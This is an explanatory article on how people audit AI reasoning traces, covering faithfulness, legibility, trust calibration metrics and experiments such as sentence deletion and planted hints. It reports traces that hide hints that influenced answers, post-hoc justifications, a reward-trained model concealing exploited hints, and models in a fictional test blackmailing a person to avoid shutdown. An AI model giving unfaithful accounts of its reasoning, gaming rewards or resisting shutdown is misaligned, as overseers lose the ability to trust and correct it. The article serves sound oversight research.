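# Human auditing of AI reasoning traces and the calibration of trust

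## What is a reasoning trace, and who checks it?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that an AI language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. It usually reads like someone working out a problem on paper, with a restatement of the question, some steps, perhaps a second thought, and a result. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such text before answering. People who rely on these models, or are responsible for what the models do, often read the trace to decide whether to accept the output. Reading it for that purpose is an audit, and the person responsible for the check is a supervisor.

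A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It takes in everything written so far, computes one more token, adds it to the end and starts again. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) write this as Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ), where S₀ is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means joining the new token to the end. Only the text carries over from one round to the next. They compare the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add a single word each time. This person would write down intermediate results to preserve them, but might also do several sums mentally and write only the last, or use private abbreviations that a visitor would misread. Later computation can therefore depend on a trace that omits or disguises much of the work.

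### One sum in three texts

A raw reasoning trace is the text exactly as the model produced it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, prints the model's full output for a school arithmetic problem. A robe needs 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. R1 wrote about 400 words. It restated the problem, considered what "half that much" referred to, settled on half of the blue, and reached 2 + 1 = 3 about halfway through. It then went back over the wording three times. On the last pass it considered whether the white might be half of the total, rejected that reading, and ended with 3. This length is not unusual. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) gives an example in which R1 used 619 tokens to add one and two.

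A trace summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace, and many products show only that. For the robe, it might read: "White is half of blue, so 1 bolt. After a check of the wording, the total is 3." This leaves out the other interpretation the model tried. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) uses a second model to condense R1's traces to under 250 words and prints one of the summaries, for a calculus problem. The raw trace contains a symmetry rule, a doubt about whether the rule always holds, and a derivation of it. Of these, the summary keeps only the rule.

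A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer has been reached. R1's numbered solution to the robe problem (blue 2, white 1, total 3) is one, because R1 had already reached 3 in the trace above it. For a purer example, Palod and colleagues gave another model, DeepSeek V3, only the question and R1's answer, and told it to explain why the answer was correct, even when it was wrong. For an easy sum, the three texts agree and look much the same, but only the raw trace was written while R1 was still working on the answer.

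### Where traces came from

Reasoning traces began as a way to get better answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave a model a few examples with the steps written out, followed by the question they wanted answered. One question was about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the examples gave only the answers, the model answered 27. When they included the steps, it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and answered 9. There was no benefit when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer, or when it wrote a row of dots instead of the reasoning.

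From 2024 developers trained models to do this by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which solved 74% of the problems on a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training of its models in more detail. R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, was rewarded for giving a correct final answer and for placing its reasoning between two markers. The developers put no constraint on the reasoning itself. This matters to auditors because R1-Zero earned no reward for giving a true account of how it reached an answer. Its responses grew longer as training went on, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. Some traces mixed English and Chinese, so for R1 the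 company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

### What an audit may try to establish

Someone reading the robe trace may want to know whether the answer, 3, is correct, whether each written step is valid, or whether the text shows what determined the answer. Answering yes to one question does not answer the others.

A model can reach a right answer through a false step. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three leading models had written to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists labelled most of them, two language models labelled all of them in a structured debate, and the lead author settled the disagreements. In the end, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a false step somewhere. In most of the 24, the error was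 harmless: a slip the model later repaired, a wrong side remark, or a numerical error too small to matter. In two, the argument for the answer failed outright. One question asked, among other things, whether a violin's resonance frequency moves up or down when a mute goes on the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but it argued from a fall in *amplitude*, when the actual cause is the added mass.

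The researchers found only two such cases in 237 and present them as illustrations, not as a rate. In 2022, Wei and colleagues read 50 traces with correct answers from an older model and found that two (4%) had reached the answer by coincidence. Correct answers after a bad step can be common when a model has to reason from a document. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of reasoning, 49.5% of the traces with at least one step judged unsupported by the supplied text still ended in the correct answer. Sometimes the model had relied on correct information from its training instead of the text.

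Sound steps with a wrong answer are rarer, since valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion. But a well-reasoned answer can be marked wrong when the question leaves a premise open. Yeadon and colleagues dropped a question about metal fatigue because the official answer assumed 10 million load cycles, when 1 million is an equally standard choice. A model that chose 1 million would have been marked wrong despite sound reasoning. They judged the official answer incorrect or physically defective for 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely, so even the simplest audit needs an answer key that someone has checked.

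Checking steps is also harder than checking answers. In their pilot, six annotators read 18 solutions, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time on whether the answer was right, 86% on whether there was any error, and 43% on which step was the first false one. Much of the disagreement was about exploration. Under the rule they adopted, trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error, but making a false claim along the way is. It is easy to mistake success at checking answers for success at checking steps. On their 237 solutions, a checker that only compared the final answer with the key would score 0.888 on balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions flagged and the share of clean ones passed, but it would miss all 24 flawed solutions that reached the right answer.

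A text can also have a right answer and sound steps without showing what determined the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the activity inside a version of the company's model Claude as it added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described carrying the 1, as schools teach. That method is correct, but Claude had not used it. This was a post-hoc explanation, and a trace can go wrong in the same way. For the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote as though it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no sign of. But for the square root of 0.64, they found the intermediate step inside the model as well as in the text.

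A reasoning trace that appears before an answer did not necessarily produce it. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), researchers gave a model a student's wrong answer and had it write reasoning that would lead there. In one case, the model correctly computed 18, then altered the computation to arrive at 36, the answer it had been given.

A trace can also be wrong and still show what determined the answer. Suppose R1 had kept its discarded reading of the robe problem, in which white is half of the total. White would then equal blue, and the answer would be 4. If that misreading really produced the 4, a trace recording it would have wrong steps and a wrong result, but it would be useful to a supervisor because it would show where the mistake was.

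### Faithfulness, plausibility and legibility

Faithfulness is how far a trace reflects what determined the answer. Plausibility is how convincing the trace seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) drew this distinction before reasoning models existed. In its example, a judge sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst case may be that the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, and the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning. Convincing text has since become easy to produce. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) links the fluent, human-sounding explanations of language models partly to training on human feedback.

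Researchers use "faithful" in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that some work on made-up content uses it to mean agreement with the user's input. The figure from *GRACE* measures agreement with a supplied text and doesn't show what happened inside the model.

Legibility is how easily a person can follow a trace without help. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores it from 0 (gibberish or a language other than the user's) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). Confused or mistaken reasoning can still score 4. The paper separately scores coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. A trace in the wrong language can therefore score 0 for legibility even if its coverage is complete.

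A legible trace may still mislead readers about which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, studied a trace in which a model working on a geometry problem wrote two nearly identical self-checks for an error in the set-up. They reran the model many times from each point in the trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The first check did not change that rate, while the second found a sign error in one point's position and raised the rate from about 52% to about 94%. A reader with only the text could not have told which check mattered. Reading a trace is enough to judge its legibility, and plausibility is the impression that reading leaves. Assessing faithfulness requires experiments like this one or tools that look inside the model, and even then, as Emmons and colleagues note, nobody can yet measure it directly.

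In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) distinguish a trace from how a product displays it, and argue that an accurate or faithful trace can still make a mistake hard to find.

### Who does the checking

The most common supervisor is the ordinary user, who often asks a question because they can't answer it themselves. Palod and colleagues designed their study around such users. They recruited high-school graduates and gave them problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, because they expected such readers to know enough science to follow an explanation but too little to verify the answer.

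Domain experts such as doctors, judges and engineers use the model's output as one input to a decision they make themselves, and they can check its steps against what they already know. The physicists who labelled solutions for Yeadon and colleagues could also draw on their own expertise, but no patient or defendant depended on their judgments.

Some supervisors see the work only after it is finished. For example, a manager might pull one in every fifty closed insurance claims and read how the model handled it. That is too late to stop a mistake in that claim, but the manager may notice that the same mistake recurs across claims.

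Staff at the developer or an outside evaluator read traces to learn about the model itself, and faithfulness matters most to them. When OpenAI launched o1, it wrote that it might one day monitor the trace for signs that the model was manipulating the user, "assuming it is faithful and legible". The company hid the raw trace from users and showed them a model-written summary. Supervisors therefore differ in what they can read as well as in what they know.

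Many people who check reasoning traces oversee systems that may be better at the task than they are. In 2024, o1 outscored the PhD holders OpenAI had recruited to take a test in physics, biology and chemistry. In the study by Yeadon and colleagues, the three models got 65% of their answers right on physics problems that only a specialist can mark, and the team had the resources for physicists to read only 174 of the 237 solutions. Supervisors have little need of a trace if they can work out the answer themselves, but if they can't, they often have to decide from the trace alone whether to act on the answer.

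## How can one tell whether a supervisor's trust is justified?

A supervisor who accepts a right answer after reading its trace may have checked it well or may have been lucky. Telling which requires a record of which answers the supervisor accepted from a series that included some wrong ones.

### Trust, reliance and justified reliance

Engineers faced this problem with autopilots and factory controls long before language models. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research and defined trust as an attitude, namely a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance, by contrast, is a behaviour, which for an auditor means accepting a model's output and acting on it.

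Trust affects reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. Conversely, *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice.

People can rely on a system too much or too little, which studies of AI advice usually call overreliance and underreliance. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit of automation.

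Reliance is justified when a person accepts right output and rejects wrong output because they can tell one from the other. Most researchers call this appropriate reliance, but they have not agreed on how to measure it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) identifies 22 experiments that measured it from people's decisions. Ten counted how often people followed right and wrong advice. Another ten compared each final decision with the person's decision before seeing the advice, and two looked at whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed.

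Lee and See distinguish the calibration, resolution and specificity of trust. Trust is well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do, and it has good resolution when it rises and falls with the system's capability. A supervisor who is 80% confident in every answer from a model that gets 80% right has perfect calibration but no resolution. Trust can also be specific to one function, as when a supervisor trusts a model's algebra but not its reading of the question.

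Asking people how much they trust a model is easy, and their answers partly predict how much they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so their statements accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.95 between trust on a scale from 0 to 10 and how often people switched to the AI's answer. These correlations are probably higher partly because they compare averages for each level of trust, which smooths out differences between people.

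The same study also shows that a high trust score does not by itself mean the trust is justified. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. But when their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

### Two supervisors and 100 answers

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. Two supervisors read the traces and accept or reject each answer. Supervisor A accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. Supervisor B accepts 64 right and 4 wrong. These counts give three basic measures:

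- **Share of right answers accepted** = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers. This is how often a good answer gets through: 95% for A and 80% for B.
- **Share of wrong answers accepted** = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers. This is the rate of overreliance: 70% for A and 20% for B.
- **False trust** = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted. This is how much of what the supervisor let through was bad: 14 out of 90 for A (16%) and 4 out of 68 for B (6%).

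False trust, a measure Palod and colleagues use, is easy to confuse with the share of wrong answers accepted. Both count the wrong answers a person accepts, but false trust also depends on how often the model is right. If A and B kept the same habits with a model that got only half its answers right, A's false trust would rise to 42% and B's to 20%. Palod and colleagues also warn that a person can keep false trust low by rejecting nearly everything.

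A agrees with the model in 90% of decisions and B in 68%, a measure that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the agreement fraction. A also makes slightly more correct judgements, 82 (76 acceptances and 6 rejections) against B's 80 (64 acceptances and 16 rejections).

But a supervisor who accepted everything unread would also make 80 correct judgements. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in job tests where candidates may use AI. Its "AI floor" is the score a candidate can get by handing in the AI's own output. Here the floor is 80, so B's score only matches it and A's is barely higher. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of accepting everything, because it gives right and wrong answers equal weight. It is 0.63 for A, 0.80 for B and 0.50 for accepting everything.

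### Separating discrimination from leniency

A supervisor can accept many wrong answers either because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones or because they are willing to let doubtful cases through. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes applying the theory to people who oversee AI.

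The theory assumes that a supervisor forms an impression of how sound each answer looks. Right answers tend to look sounder than wrong ones, but the impressions overlap. The supervisor accepts every answer above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression of right answers and the average impression of wrong ones. The position of the cut-off, written c, measures leniency:

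d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, 0.52 for 70%, 0.84 for 80% and 1.64 for 95%. Shares below 50% get negative values, so 20% gives −0.84. A d′ of 0 means the supervisor accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. A negative c means the supervisor leans towards accepting answers.

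For A, d′ is 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. For B, it is 0.84 + 0.84, or about 1.7.

| Measure | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 76 of 80 (95%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Agreement with the model | 90% | 68% |
| False trust | 16% | 6% |
| Correct judgements | 82 | 80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.1 | 1.7 |
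| Leniency (c) | −1.1 (lenient) | 0 (neutral) |

B is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but which is more useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 4 right ones, while B accepts 4 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. If both errors are equally harmful, A does slightly better. B does better if accepting a wrong answer is more than 1.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. For example, if a needless rejection leads to ten minutes of rework and a wrong acceptance wastes an hour, A's errors waste 14 hours and 40 minutes and B's waste 6 hours and 40 minutes. If a wrong acceptance were more than 16 times as harmful as a needless rejection, rejecting everything would do less harm than using B.

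Leniency is also easier to change than sensitivity, because an employer can tell a supervisor to be stricter or more lenient. If B became lenient enough to accept 76 right answers, as A does, the theory predicts that B would accept about 10 wrong ones, compared with A's 14. An employer who could set the supervisor's leniency would therefore choose B, regardless of which kind of error is worse.

These calculations assume that the supervisor's impressions of right and wrong answers form bell curves of equal width, which can't be confirmed from a simple record of acceptances. The formulas also fail when a supervisor accepts all or none of the right answers, or all or none of the wrong ones, because z is then infinite. Researchers usually avoid this by adding a small correction to the counts, which affects the results most when there are few answers.

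### Does confidence track correctness?

A supervisor can say how likely each answer is to be right, which gives more information than just accepting or rejecting it. Several measures compare this stated confidence with whether the answer was right. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) used these measures in *Explaining Too Much?* to study people who solved logic problems with an AI's help. In the formulas below, p is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

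- **Calibration bias** = average p − share of answers that were right. A positive value means overconfidence and a negative value means underconfidence.
- **Brier score** = average of (p − y)². This is the typical squared distance between confidence and outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.
- **Area under the curve** = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means that every right answer ranks above every wrong one.

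These measures can disagree sharply. On the 100 answers above, a supervisor who said 80% every time would have no calibration bias and a Brier score of 0.16, but an area of only 0.5. A supervisor who said 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one would have a perfect area of 1, but would be underconfident by 22 percentage points and have a worse Brier score, about 0.18. A good Brier score is therefore weak evidence that someone can spot errors, especially when the model is usually right. If a model gets 95% of answers right, a supervisor who always says 95% scores about 0.05.

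It also matters whose answer the confidence refers to. Fernandes and colleagues applied these formulas to people's confidence in their own final answers after seeing the AI's. Someone who has just corrected a model's mistake should be confident in their own answer but have no confidence in the model's. The researchers left out meta-d′, a signal-detection measure of how well confidence tracks correctness, because ten problems per person were too few to estimate it reliably.

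### Would the supervisor have been right anyway?

Even a supervisor with a high d′ may owe nothing to the model or its trace. If they had already worked out the answer, accepting it only shows that they and the model agree. Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer first, then show the AI's advice and let them revise. They count only cases where the two disagree and one of them is right:

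- **Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right. This is how often good advice corrects a mistake.
- **Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong. This is how often a good answer survives bad advice.

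Suppose supervisor A had answered all 100 questions before seeing the model's answers. Of the 80 the model got right, A had also got 70 right and switched to the model's answer on 6 of the other 10, for a relative AI reliance of 60%. Of the 20 the model got wrong, A had got 10 right and kept the right answer on 6 of them, for a relative self-reliance of 60%. On the remaining 10, A had made the same mistake as the model. A still accepted 76 right answers and 14 wrong ones, but gave up a right answer for a wrong one only four times. Schemmer and colleagues consider this partly an ethical distinction, between an AI that misleads someone and a person who could not have solved the problem anyway.

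An older measure, the switch fraction, is how often people switch to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that neither measure shows whether people's behaviour was appropriate.

The two ratios by Schemmer and colleagues need to be read together. In their experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a simple classifier. Without explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to right advice 30% of the time (relative AI reliance), and people whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 72% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong advice 28% of the time, almost as often as to right advice. The researchers took the 72%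 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people mostly kept their first answer whatever the AI advised. Those who also saw which words had influenced the classifier switched to right advice 39% of the time and to wrong advice 31% of the time, so they discriminated between the two only a little.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found that across ten datasets from medicine, misinformation and other fields, people who disagreed with the AI took its advice in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% where it was wrong. They conclude that people are too poor at telling good advice from bad and also take too little advice overall. In one set of hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people alone were 51% accurate, so accepting more of its advice would have helped people even if they had judged it no better.

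Schemmer and colleagues also propose a stricter test, which counts reliance as appropriate only if the person and the AI perform better together than either does alone. The participants in their study did not meet this standard.

These measures suit doctors and other experts better than ordinary users. Someone who can't solve a problem has few correct first answers to stick to, so their relative self-reliance is calculated from few cases or none. Palod and colleagues asked for a first answer only when participants said they knew it immediately.

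### What a study's design allows it to show

A study needs enough wrong answers to measure overreliance. With only 20 wrong answers, accepting two more of them would lower supervisor B's d′ from 1.7 to 1.4. Researchers therefore often show people more errors than they would normally see. Schemmer and colleagues used a classifier that was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half its advice was wrong. Palod and colleagues gave each participant four right and four wrong answers, because people who blindly trust a near-perfect model are right most of the time.

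Peh and colleagues calculate how much less a test item tells us about a candidate when the AI can often pass it alone. If the AI's own output passes the item with probability f, and the candidate passes it with probability P, the item gives only 1 − f/P of the information about the candidate that it would give if the AI's own output never passed. With f at 0.8 and P at 0.9, that is one ninth.

Adding errors inflates false trust in the study compared with a product that makes fewer mistakes. Readers can recalculate false trust for the real error rate from the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, but only if those shares would stay the same when errors are rarer. That is doubtful when participants learn how they are doing. Srinivasan and Thomason told people the correct answer after each of 30 problems and asked about their trust again, because they expected each result to change it.

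Researchers also have to choose between a model's own errors and planted ones. Palod and colleagues used questions that DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong, and Fernandes and colleagues chose ten questions on which both of their models scored five. Srinivasan and Thomason mostly used a simulated assistant that drew a confidence level between 50% and 95%, gave the right answer with that probability, and otherwise picked a wrong option at random. About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used simulated AI. Simulation lets researchers control the number of errors, but Schemmer and colleagues note that people can learn to recognise only systematic errors, since random ones follow no pattern. A planted error in a trace may also clash with the steps after it, which could make it easier to find than an error the model made and then built on.

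The result also depends on whether participants could solve the problem unaided. People who can solve it may check the answer without using the trace, so their success is weak evidence that the trace helped. Results from people who can't solve it show how the trace affects their judgement, but not what a specialist would get from it. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, so most of this evidence is about novices. Twenty of the 22 asked participants for an answer before showing the advice. This shows who changed their mind, but it also gives participants their own answer to compare with the advice, which a user who reads the model's answer first doesn't have.

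Finally, how much participants rely on a model depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Palod and colleagues paid 25 cents for each correct judgement, so accepting a wrong answer cost participants as much as rejecting a right one. A doctor reading a diagnosis faces different consequences and would probably set a different cut-off, so a study's estimate of discrimination is likely to carry over to real work better than its estimate of leniency. It is still worth asking participants about trust, because a trace could make people feel better about a model without helping them judge its answers, and only a study that measures both can detect that.

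## Does a trace show how the model reached its answer?

A supervisor who finds a mistake in a trace often wants to know which earlier sentences led the model to it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can work this out by reading. They deleted sentences one at a time to find out which deletions changed what the model wrote next, then asked 80 people to pick out the sentences that mattered. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

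### The sentence-deletion experiment

The traces came from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 school arithmetic problems. The researchers chose a target sentence in a trace, removed one earlier sentence, left everything else in place and had the model write the target again. In slightly simplified notation, the target sₜ depends on an earlier sentence sᵢ if

M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without sᵢ)

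Here q is the question, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always took the most probable next token, so any difference had to come from the deletion. Another language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences out of 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the cases in between.

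They turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed the problem, the trace up to the target, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which changed the target when deleted. As a clue, participants also saw how the replacement sentence began. All were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the better scorers earned a bonus. Across 4,000 responses, the best participant got 48% right and the worst 12%. Neither a scientific background, experience with AI, nor more time on a question helped. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants agreed on a sentence, but that sentence was correct only 40% of the time.

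One question concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Option A is an opening remark that James is doing sprints, and B restates the problem, including the 60 metres. C is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", and D is a proposal to understand the components. The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it is the only option that contains the number. When C was deleted, the model's next sentence began "So first, maybe I should find". Deleting B made no difference, since the model could still get the 60 metres from the question.

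### What the deletions measured

The sprint question shows that a reader and the test can use different criteria. Someone who picks B is explaining where the number came from, while the test looks for the sentence whose deletion changes what the model writes. A sentence can fail that test because the same fact appears elsewhere. The deletion shows only that the model didn't need B to get the 60, and it may well have taken the 60 from B in the original run.

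Deleting a filler sentence can also change the wording without changing the substance. In another trace, R1 worked out the price of 16 glasses, reached the correct total of $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought the crucial sentence was the one that calculated the discounted price, but it was the opening, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model skipped the check and went straight to stating the total. In a question that participants answered well, deleting "Let me calculate 25% of 16" led the model to multiply by 0.25 instead of dividing by 4, which gives the same result.

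The experiment recorded only the next sentence, so it doesn't show which deletions would have changed the final answer. Because the model always chose the most probable token, a deletion that switched it between two almost equally likely openings counted as much as one that removed a number it needed.

The 29% average also combines very different scores for the two models, 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The R1 score is poor but well above chance. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that participants were following a rule that led them to choose the wrong sentence. With only 50 questions, a different selection could have changed the overall average by several points.

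*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines a further weakness of deletion, which is that the model may bring the deleted idea back later. Edited traces may also contain text the model would never have written, and the model may respond oddly to it. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences into traces, the effect on the model's decision was close to zero. The effects were much larger when they had the model generate many continuations and chose one with the intended meaning. They therefore measured a sentence's importance by regenerating everything after it, repeatedly if necessary, until its content had disappeared from the whole trace.

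Results from this better method still give readers reason for caution. Macar and colleagues applied it to a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a person to avoid being shut down. Some traces contained sentences saying that the model's survival came before ethics, which a reader would naturally take for the motive. Those sentences were the easiest to eliminate, and doing so barely changed how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

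There is good reason to doubt that a reader can tell from the text alone what drove a model. Checking the content is a different task, which the deletion experiment didn't test. A supervisor can confirm that 3 × 3 × 60 is 540 without knowing which sentences influenced which. Nobody asked participants whether a step was correct, and the models had solved all 15 problems, so there were no wrong answers to catch. The experiment also didn't compare the traces with human writing, so it is unclear whether people would be any better at picking out the influential sentences in another person's working.

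### Planting a hint

A trace can also mislead by leaving out something that changed the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes a faithful trace as one through which information flows from the prompt to the answer. If information can also reach the answer directly from the prompt, a reader of the trace will not see its effect.

Researchers look for such shortcuts by planting something in the prompt. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* traces the approach to a 2023 paper by Turpin, Michael and colleagues, who compared similar questions that differed in one biasing feature. The feature affected the answers, but the traces did not mention it. In the usual version today, a model first answers a multiple-choice question normally. It then gets the same question with a hint towards a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor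 favours (A). If the model switches to (A), the researchers take the hint to have influenced it and check whether the trace acknowledges this:

Faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested models with six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not evidence that a trace was complete. When further training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its traces mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

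Those percentages can change from one study to the next. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 10,276 answers influenced by hints. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size explained little of the difference. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated R1, and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

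The result depends heavily on who or what judges the traces. Young had two systems judge the same set. In one, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the answer depended on the hint. The other accepted any trace with a telling phrase, such as "the professor said", and passed the rest to a panel of three language models.

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and panel |
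|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Authority | A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | A tag that appears to hold the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access | An answer taken from a database without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The same traces can look almost completely candid about the professor's opinion or only half candid, depending on the test. Much of that gap probably comes from traces that mention the professor but present the answer as the result of independent reasoning. In a companion paper on the same traces, Young (2026) concludes that faithfulness, as these tests define it, is not an objective property of a model.

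Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into the same problem when they repeated Anthropic's test on 30 models in *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026). They could not reproduce the R1 results. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, R1 looked much more faithful than Anthropic had reported. With Claude 3 Opus, an older model, the score came close to the published one. They had no independent labels to show which judge was right. Across all 30 models, however, traces acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones.

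A supervisor who reads only the final answer will probably see even less evidence of the hint. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its traces but in none of its answers.

Even when a trace mentions a hint, the hint may not have affected the answer in the way the trace describes. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied selected cases with a professor's hint and found that 73% of the traces mentioned it. They then tried seven ways of locating the hint's effect inside the model, but none isolated a compact mechanism, so they could not confirm that the hint had worked as the traces described.

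### Traces that are correct but incomplete

Planted hints usually point to a wrong answer, so a trace that omits the hint has to justify a mistake, which a knowledgeable reader may notice. In *Correct but Incomplete* (2026), Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie instead gave six small models questions in arithmetic, elementary science and general knowledge, with the correct answer added to the prompt as a guess by the user. They then examined 30 traces from each model, all from cases where the model had been wrong without the guess and right with it.

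Across the six models, 173 of these 180 traces left out the user's guess (90% to 100%, depending on the model). Of those 173, 87 still gave a logically valid derivation of the answer (37% to 59%, depending on the model). A reader could not tell from these 87 traces that the model had been given the answer.

If the derivation is sound, a supervisor who only has to approve that one answer loses nothing, but generalising from it to other answers can cause harm. Richards and colleagues compare a trace to a worked exam answer, from which an examiner infers that the student can solve similar problems. An examiner who doesn't know that the student had the answer sheet will expect too much of them next time. Similarly, a supervisor who reads ten sound traces and then doesn't check the eleventh is trusting an ability that the model may not have.

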